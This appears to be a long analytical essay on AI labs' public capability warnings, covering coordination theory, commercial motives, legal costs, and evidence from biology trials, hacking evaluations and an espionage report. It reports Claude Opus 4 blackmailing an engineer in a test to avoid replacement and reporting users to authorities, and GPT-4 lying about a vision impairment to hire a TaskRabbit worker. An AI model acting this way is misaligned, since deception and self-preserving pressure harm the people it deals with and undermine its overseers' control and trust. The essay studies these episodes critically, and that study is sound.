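A lab could achieve the same thing without publishing if it knew whom to tell. Chwe compares sending the same email with the recipients visible and with them hidden. Only the first lets recipients know who else has received it. A lab could send both vendors one email with both addresses visible. To reach thousands of firms that it cannot list, it would need something closer to a Super Bowl ad, which viewers know many others are watching.

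Many defensive measures do not depend on common knowledge. A hospital benefits from installing a security update whatever its neighbours do, so a private warning would give it enough reason to act. Chwe also distinguishes coordination problems from free-rider problems, in which each party would rather leave the work to others. Screening DNA orders may be partly a free-rider problem, because a company that skips the checks saves money and might win customers from those that perform them. A public warning would not remove that incentive, though it might help build support for a law that did.

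### When people listen too closely

Publicity helps people coordinate, but it can also lead them to rely too heavily on a mistaken statement. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who want their actions to match both the truth and what others are doing. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has private information. Because the public signal is a better guide to what others will do, each person rationally gives it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

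If *α* is the precision of the public signal (one divided by the variance of its errors), *β* is the precision of each person's private information, and *r* is the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1, the public signal gets a weight of

*α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)).

Suppose private information is 16 times as precise as the public signal (*α* = 1, *β* = 16) and *r* is 0.75. People who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of 1/17, or about 6%, but here they give it 20%. The average squared distance between their actions and the truth is 0.08, compared with 0.0625 without the public signal. With the same private information, the public signal would have to be more than eight times as precise to bring people's actions closer to the truth on average.

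The conditions for such harm are demanding. A small improvement in the public signal makes people worse off only if *r* is above 0.5 and *β* is greater than *α* / ((2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)). Since (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is at most 1/8, private information must be more than eight times as precise as the public signal. A reply to Morris and Shin, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, is subtitled to say that their model is "Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con". Morris and Shin themselves show that a more accurate public signal always helps when people have no private information.

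Outsiders know very little about a lab's unreleased model, so a public warning about it is unlikely to displace better information. They know much more about their own weaknesses. A hospital's security chief may know that untested backups are the most urgent problem, but if the board, the insurer and other hospitals are all talking about a lab's latest warning, the chief may still find it safer to spend the budget on defending against AI-powered attacks. Morris and Shin point out that heavy reliance on public information also gives people less reason to acquire their own. A government, for example, could spend less on the independent tests that would show whether the lab was right.

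## What do labs gain and lose by warning?

How far readers should discount a warning depends partly on what the lab gains by issuing it. Critics allege that warnings win attention, attract investors, lead to rules that burden rivals, distract from present harms and hide a shortage of computing power. Much of the evidence is opinion, often from people with interests of their own, but researchers have measured a few of these effects or something close to them.

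### Attention and a reputation for being ahead

In April 2026, Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that it was "clearly incredible marketing" for Anthropic to limit Mythos to a few organisations while warning of its hacking ability. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared this to telling people that you are about to drop a bomb on them and adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million".

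In fact, Anthropic was giving participants up to that much free usage before charging them. Altman also runs Anthropic's main rival, which by September was itself announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level. He knows publicity well, so his remark is better evidence that warnings make good publicity than that Anthropic issued this one for that purpose.

Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, had no doubt that AI agents would become dangerous hackers, but he still mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick" of introducing such products with cute cartoons, according to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*. The same article reports that the heads of America's biggest banks met the Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman that week to discuss the model. Such a meeting would be hard for most sales departments to arrange, and large banks are the kind of customer that AI labs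 want.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* calls alarming stories in system cards "the best advertising money can't buy". Its main example comes from OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, which described how the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a test meant to keep out robots. The model told the worker it had a vision impairment. OpenAI left out that the testers had instructed the model to hire someone, supplied an account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. The historian Yuval Noah Harari later repeated the story on television and in the New York Times as evidence that AI could manipulate people.

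The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, whatever OpenAI's reason. Quanta Magazine also argues that labs have no duty to publish system cards, so they must have some other reason to include frightening stories. OpenAI had no such duty for GPT-4, which came out before California's law.

Harari was trying to alarm people about AI, but he also gave OpenAI free publicity. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and presents them as dangers instead of benefits. Vinsel was mainly describing academics and journalists, but a lab can start the process itself by issuing a warning that its critics will repeat.

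Repeating a lab's warning is criti-hype only if the lab has exaggerated what its model can do; otherwise it is ordinary news. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large US firms with access to Mythos more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. Some security researchers still dispute how far Mythos surpassed cheaper models, but the product behind this warning was clearly useful.

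### Whether warnings win customers' trust

Attention helps sales only if it doesn't frighten customers away. Gioino (2026) argues in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that it often does frighten them away. By the 1930s airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might remind passengers of crashes. Pan Am advertised its security during the 1980s, until a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988. According to an aviation security expert whom Gioino cites, the industry finally stopped using the word "safe" because of the disaster.

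Gioino thinks engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors take Anthropic's warnings as signs of diligence, but that the warnings put off the general public. Anthropic has also used danger in a television advertisement, which opened on a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman wrote that he had taken it for satire. The advertisement is unusually direct evidence that Anthropic considers candour about risk part of its brand, though it doesn't show that the candour is insincere.

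The public is wary of AI. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, and a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Dario Amodei denies that warnings are the main cause. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, he blamed decades-old distrust of companies and governments, and AI companies' failure so far to deliver the benefits they had promised. He added that curing cancer would do more to restore trust than saying that AI will cure it. The polls cannot show whether he is right, because they do not compare people who have heard labs' warnings with similar people who haven't.

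Experiments can make that comparison, but the available ones test a different kind of warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tended to flatter its users. A basic notice that users were dealing with AI had no detectable effect on how people saw the system. Two labels that were more explicit, one about flattery and one about its effects, lowered people's stated likelihood of using the system again by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, respectively. Even the larger effect is small. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone who saw the flattery label would be less inclined to return than someone who saw no label about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

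*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI-generated content, found that some participants instead took a disclaimer about AI as a sign that the system was honest, and trusted it more.

These labels warned people that a product might mislead them. A lab that issues a capability warning says almost the opposite, that its product works dangerously well, so the effect could easily differ. The experiments also did not study corporate buyers, who matter most to a company like Anthropic. No experiment seems to have tested whether a capability warning makes purchasing managers more or less likely to buy the same model.

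### Raising money

*OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, June 2026) pointed out that within the same fortnight, both labs had called for a global slowdown in AI development, released new flagship models and filed to go public.

Kirsten Korosec, an editor at TechCrunch, suggested in September that a lab that describes such dangers may also be showing off to investors, and that the market might even value a more dangerous model more highly. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese account of the TechCrunch discussion, adds that she did not think the warnings were necessarily planned as marketing and believed many researchers and executives were sincerely worried.

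Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports the views of people in finance. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, said that whether a company might end civilisation did not usually come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that investors were mostly interested in revenue, but that publicity about the risks was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". If AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments may feel they have to buy it to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported a more negative view, that talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in a company and dilute other shareholders.

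Anthropic's share sale in November was successful. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). US share indexes had meanwhile fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion. The first-day gain of about $13.9 billion on paper went to the people who had bought at $83, not to Anthropic.

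We can't tell from this how much the warnings contributed, because investors could also see Anthropic's revenue, growth and products. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX held the previous record, having raised $75 billion in June. SpaceX's filing had a far shorter list of risks, so a company can raise money on this scale without predicting catastrophe. But Anthropic's warnings of extinction did not scare off enough investors to spoil the sale.

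Earlier share-price movements are more informative about how investors read warnings, though Anthropic was not yet a listed company. Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security software, fell after the Mythos leak (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). They rose when Anthropic named the two companies as Glasswing partners (Webull, *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*) and fell again two days after the launch (CRN, *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*).

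| News in 2026 | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of the Mythos draft (27 March, during trading) | Down 5% | Down 5% |
| Both companies named as Glasswing partners (after the 7 April announcement) | Up 6.2% | Up nearly 5% |
| Wider fall in software shares (9 April, at the close) | Down 7.5% | Down 3.9% |

On 9 April an index of large US software companies fell 3.1%, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). One market strategist told Reuters that if Mythos was as strong as Anthropic said, it exposed the weakness of existing software and showed that AI was catching up with software companies. Investors therefore seem to have treated a security warning as news about competition, much as the promotional reading predicts.

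But the first fall came after an accidental leak, and software shares had also been falling for months for other reasons. News about AI can move shares even when it contains no warning of danger. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that, after news about AI agents early in 2026, shares fell most at the companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened, though it calls this result exploratory. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares with more exposure to AI did better than those with less around the dates of 29 model releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. To measure what a warning adds, researchers would have to compare launches with warnings to similar launches without them. There seems to be no such study, and labs may warn mainly about their best models, which would make the comparison difficult.

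### Rules that burden rivals

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated company shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by burdening its rivals. The Star reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos, Sacks complained of the company's "history of scare tactics" but said that the world had to take the threat seriously. A warning can be true and also help a company that wants new rules.

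In principle, a safety law can give large labs an advantage over smaller ones. Suppose a law costs every lab $10 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. A lab with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a lab with revenue of $100 million would spend 10%. The larger lab might support the law despite the expense, because the law would hurt its smaller competitors more.

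The American state laws, however, reserve their heavier duties for labs with large revenues. A lab just over the threshold would still pay proportionately more to comply than Anthropic, but a start-up would not have to publish a safety framework. If Anthropic was frightening legislators in order to crush start-ups, these laws are poorly suited to that aim.

Open-weight models are a better example for Sacks, because they compete with labs that charge for access. Developers also cannot easily withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a letter about open models, which left Anthropic isolated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and described the less capable ones as "a public good". But he didn't sign, and he called for tighter controls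 on what is needed to build powerful models, including the advanced chips that reach authoritarian governments. Such controls would hold back the Chinese labs that make some of the best open models.

Anthropic would plausibly gain from those controls, but so would Google and OpenAI, which also sell access to closed models and took the other side. So commercial interest alone cannot explain Anthropic's position. The company might have judged its interests differently from its rivals, or it might believe what it says about the danger. Critics would have a stronger case if they could show that Anthropic had asked for a rule that hurt competitors and did little for safety, or had opposed a useful rule because the burden fell on Anthropic itself.

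### Attention taken from present harms

Other critics think that labs benefit because their warnings draw attention away from present harms. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, calls the warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), which summarises a BBC article, reports the complaint that companies point to a threat to humanity so that people overlook environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that portraying AI as superhuman also leads people to undervalue their own judgement and agency. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes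 since its first safety policy and neglected everyday harms such as chatbot errors.

The distraction argument combines two claims. The first is that hearing about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. The second is that labs warn of catastrophe to produce this effect.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for such distraction in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated statements about what AI could do, how likely it was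 and how much it would matter.

Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not reliably reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment people thought AI slightly more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

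The third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, did not reproduce the fall. It found a rise of 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judging by the reported p-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or job losses.

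Hoes and Gilardi did not test effects on journalists and legislators, who have time for only some subjects. A senator might remain worried about chatbot errors and still spend the month's only hearing on hackers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether extinction talk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The headlines were also about AI in general, whereas many capability warnings are about software attacks that could happen this year. Those warnings do not fit neatly into either future or present harm.

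Other writers question the logic. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment by suggesting a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investors and the rush to build more powerful models then made people more worried about extinction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI danger usually goes along with concern about others.

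Even if a lab wanted to distract the public from AI's other harms, warning about extinction might not work very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations interested in AI policy, argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to engage the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that job losses, damaged relationships and mental health problems concern people more.

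### A shortage of computing power

The allegation with the least evidence is that a lab might call a model too dangerous to release when the lab actually lacks the computers to serve it to everyone. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated its computing needs, Mills reported. The high price of Mythos Preview is also consistent with its being expensive to run.

An admission about past planning does not show that Anthropic lacked capacity for this model in April. A shortage might explain why Anthropic limited access, but it is a weak explanation for the warning, because a company short of computers could raise the price further or keep a waiting list without telling the public that its model could attack any major operating system. A shortage also would not explain why Anthropic chose organisations with important software to protect instead of those willing to pay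 most.

Anthropic later widened access in stages, to infrastructure companies in June and to more security professionals in the autumn. It could have been managing the risk of misuse, waiting for more computing capacity, or both. Outsiders would need to know how much capacity Anthropic had to spare in April, and how much a general release would have used, to tell which mattered more.

### What warnings cost the labs

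Anthropic's candour backfired badly in May 2025, after it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test. Testers put the model in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. When they prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to expose the affair. In another test, the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct.

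Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, describes lurid headlines and a social media backlash after Anthropic disclosed its model's misbehavior. Some people said the test results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman welcomed the disclosure but feared that other companies would respond by revealing less. That would hurt preparedness, because a lab that tests carefully and publishes the results would look worse than one that never ran the test.

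Goldman's examples do not show that the backlash made labs keep quiet. Google had published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report weeks late in March, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April. Both happened before the backlash, so labs were already willing to disclose less. Anthropic doesn't seem to have learned to keep quiet either, since its system card for Mythos Preview was about twice as long as the one for Opus 4. California's reporting requirement has since made silence less attractive to large labs.

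Warnings have also given politicians reasons to restrict the industry far more than the labs would like. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, arguing that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity. Senator Elizabeth Warren used the warning in Anthropic's prospectus to demand closer scrutiny of its share sale. Even Sacks, who opposes the campaign to stop AI development, wanted the sale paused while someone investigated the claims of a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Direct Message News, which describes all three positions, notes that people who treat the prospectus as a confession tend to skip its conditions. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could threaten humanity if developers did not apply appropriate safeguards.

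On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Such warnings may have helped Anthropic with investors, but the plaintiffs were using them as evidence against the company a week before its shares began trading.

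Four days later, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A public warning can be a serious liability in such a case, because a company that has announced that its models may soon be able to attack well-defended systems will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected such an attack.

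Silence would not necessarily have been safer. The state could have made a worse accusation if OpenAI had known of the danger and hidden it, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did. Both suits are too recent to show how much the warnings will hurt the labs. But they weaken the theory that labs publish warnings for legal protection, because a published warning is proof that the lab knew of the danger as well as proof that it was open about it.

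### Whether a benefit shows a motive

Most of the gains from warnings that critics describe would go to a sincere lab as well as to a cynical one, so they do little to distinguish the two. Similarly, a pharmacist who tells customers that a bad flu season is coming will sell more vaccines whether or not she believes it. Her profit gives customers a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show what she thinks.

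It is hard to infer labs' motives from when they warn. They do tend to warn around launches and share sales, but a launch is also when a lab has a new capability to describe, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares for much of 2026, so any warning it gave then would have coincided with the preparations. The concern is considerably older than the sale. In 2023 Amodei signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the organisation behind the statement, said at the time that many people in the field expressed such concerns in private. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that critics were already calling the statement "self-serving hype".

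Some of the people who take the warnings at face value also have a commercial interest. In April several security company executives agreed that Mythos signalled a serious threat, and two of them worked for the Glasswing partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The TechCrunch editors had less at stake. According to 凤凰网, Anthony Ha noted that the Anthropic researcher had given up his job for his beliefs, which executives who talk about risk had not done. Sean O'Kane thought incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in did not look like polished publicity, and they gave him the impression that some labs did not fully understand how their models behaved.

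O'Kane's point applies better to incident reports than to launches. OpenAI had little apparent reason to advertise its models by having them break into another company, and the break-in led to a lawsuit from the state of California. Anthropic had much more control over how it presented Mythos and much more to gain from presenting it well. Readers can reasonably discount the superlatives in that announcement and still take the software flaws seriously.

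## Were the warned-of capabilities real?

A lab can make money from a true warning, so readers can't tell from its commercial interests whether the warning was accurate. A lab that issues a warning claims that its model has a certain ability, which outsiders can test once they have access. The lab usually also predicts harm, which depends on how attackers and defenders use the ability. If no harm follows, the lab may have exaggerated, or its precautions may have worked.

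### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. In February 2019 it published the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, says the gaps gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan.

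When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but it had found no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases. OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat, and that a determined group could build a similar model without waiting for a release.

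The ability was real. GPT-2 wrote fluent text, and OpenAI found that the output of larger versions was harder to detect. The predicted harm did not appear in those nine months, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that the public had only the smaller versions until November. OpenAI then published the model it had feared to release, so by then it judged that the danger did not justify withholding it. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once text generators were more reliable and coherent.

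This was a good prediction. By March 2025 Anthropic was seeing attackers copy text from chatbots to write phishing messages. OpenAI had identified a real danger of the technology, but the model it warned about was too weak to do much of that harm.

Oren Etzioni's Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had also released its own language model, Grover, in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This defence would hold equally if GPT-2 had been harmless, so it supports the staged release better than the warning.

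### Biology: what a model might do and what it has done

OpenAI's June 2025 forecast came true within a month in the sense that the company classified ChatGPT Agent as High. But it did so only as a precaution, and saying that a model might provide meaningful help is a much weaker claim than saying that someone has shown it does.

Suppose a lab labeled a model "High" whenever it saw at least a 20% chance that the model would give meaningful help. If the lab's estimates were accurate, four out of five models at exactly 20% would give no such help. The rule could still be sensible, because the harm from the fifth might be enormous. But a health ministry would learn more from the label about the lab's caution than about the model's ability.

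The evidence for that ability is strongest in written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which the labs had described at length.

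The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and just ten novices did the written and multiple-choice tasks. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

None of these tasks involved hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models help novices with such work, in the largest public randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.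 The other 76 could use only the internet. The models were versions without safety filters.

Participants attempted five tasks that stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use, and the inventory included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

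So few people finished that the main result is compatible with very different effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling more than half the time.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the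 trial team's own summary, calls this a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

The participants' records help explain why models with excellent test scores helped so little in the laboratory. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and the AI group became less convinced over the weeks that AI was helping them.

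This trial comes close to testing what OpenAI means by High, because internet access without chatbots is much like OpenAI's 2021 baseline. But OpenAI had rated its June 2025 models below High, so a finding of modest help is consistent with that rating and doesn't show whether later models reached High. Hong and colleagues also didn't test trained biologists, who might know which of a model's mistakes to ignore.

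Before these two studies, outsiders had little more than the labs' own test reports to go on. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Anthropic's, for using as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, a few unusually able people could create an apparent effect or hide a real one. They also criticise the studies for testing one model at a time, although a real attacker could combine several. Hong and colleagues add that public studies with human participants had mostly tested planning and looking things up.

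The labs have since made stronger claims. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates produced better plans with the model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully viable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Outsiders cannot easily check either statement. A public repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be more useful than another set of benchmark scores.

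Even if AI greatly improved laboratory skill, attacks would not rise in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which AI multiplied novices' success by five. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs materials, money, patience and intent.

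### How much of the espionage did Claude do?

Anthropic said AI had done 80–90% of the work in the hacking campaign it reported in November 2025, and the games magazine PC Gamer put the figure in a headline, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more careful account in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but said that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that building it was the hardest part. A human operator then chose a target and started the process. Anthropic's diagram of the attack shows at least four points at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work.

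Whether 80–90% is right depends on what counts as the work. Suppose, to use invented figures, the attackers spent 300 hours building the framework and 10 hours supervising it, while Claude did what would have taken people another 90 hours. Claude would have done 90% of the work of the attacks, but less than a quarter of the work of the whole project. The 90% figure matters more if the attackers can reuse the framework against many targets, because they have to build it only once. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

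Critics mainly complained that they could not check the story. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators who report an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces of the attack that other defenders can look for on their own systems. An indicator might be the address of a server the attackers used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Anthropic published no indicators. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on, and that existing tools could detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described.

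Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the output was. These were fair questions, since Anthropic itself had reported that Claude sometimes fabricated credentials and presented public information as a discovery.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements. Some outsiders could therefore test parts of the account, but the public has not seen any conclusions they reached. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack methods, has added the campaign, though a catalogue entry is not a second investigation. The entry describes the actor as "likely" connected to China, while Anthropic had attributed the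 attacks with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Other evidence makes the basic claim plausible. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Anthropic made a stronger claim when it called the campaign "a fundamental shift". Beaumont's objection and Klein's interview both suggest a narrower change, in which a few skilled people used familiar techniques much faster and against more targets. A security team would prepare for that differently than for an attacker with new methods.

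### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos Preview, so its claims about the model's hacking skill have had by far the most testing. The UK's AI Security Institute used two kinds of test. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

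The other test was a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But Mythos failed on "Cooling Tower", a network that simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through first.

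UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported that it finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three.

These networks were easier to attack than most real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the testers had already given it access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems. This is still worrying because many small companies and town councils have weakly defended systems. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

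Much of the later argument about hype confused finding flaws with exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the two. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, and compares Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Some people had judged the two models equal because they had seen scores from an early version of Mythos, or from tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

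The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Compared with their 2025 baseline, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April and 262% more in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. But Anthropic had given organisations free usage, so they were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

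Attempts to repeat the findings with other models partly support that suspicion. AISLE, a start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, AISLE knew which flaws it was testing for, and recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is easier than finding one among millions of lines. Showing that Mythos added nothing would require giving a cheaper model the same untouched software and the same budget, and counting false alarms as well as successes.

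Curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, was a harder test for Mythos. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. One project can't establish whether Mythos is better, especially a project that other tools had already checked, but Anthropic's announcement lacked this kind of comparison.

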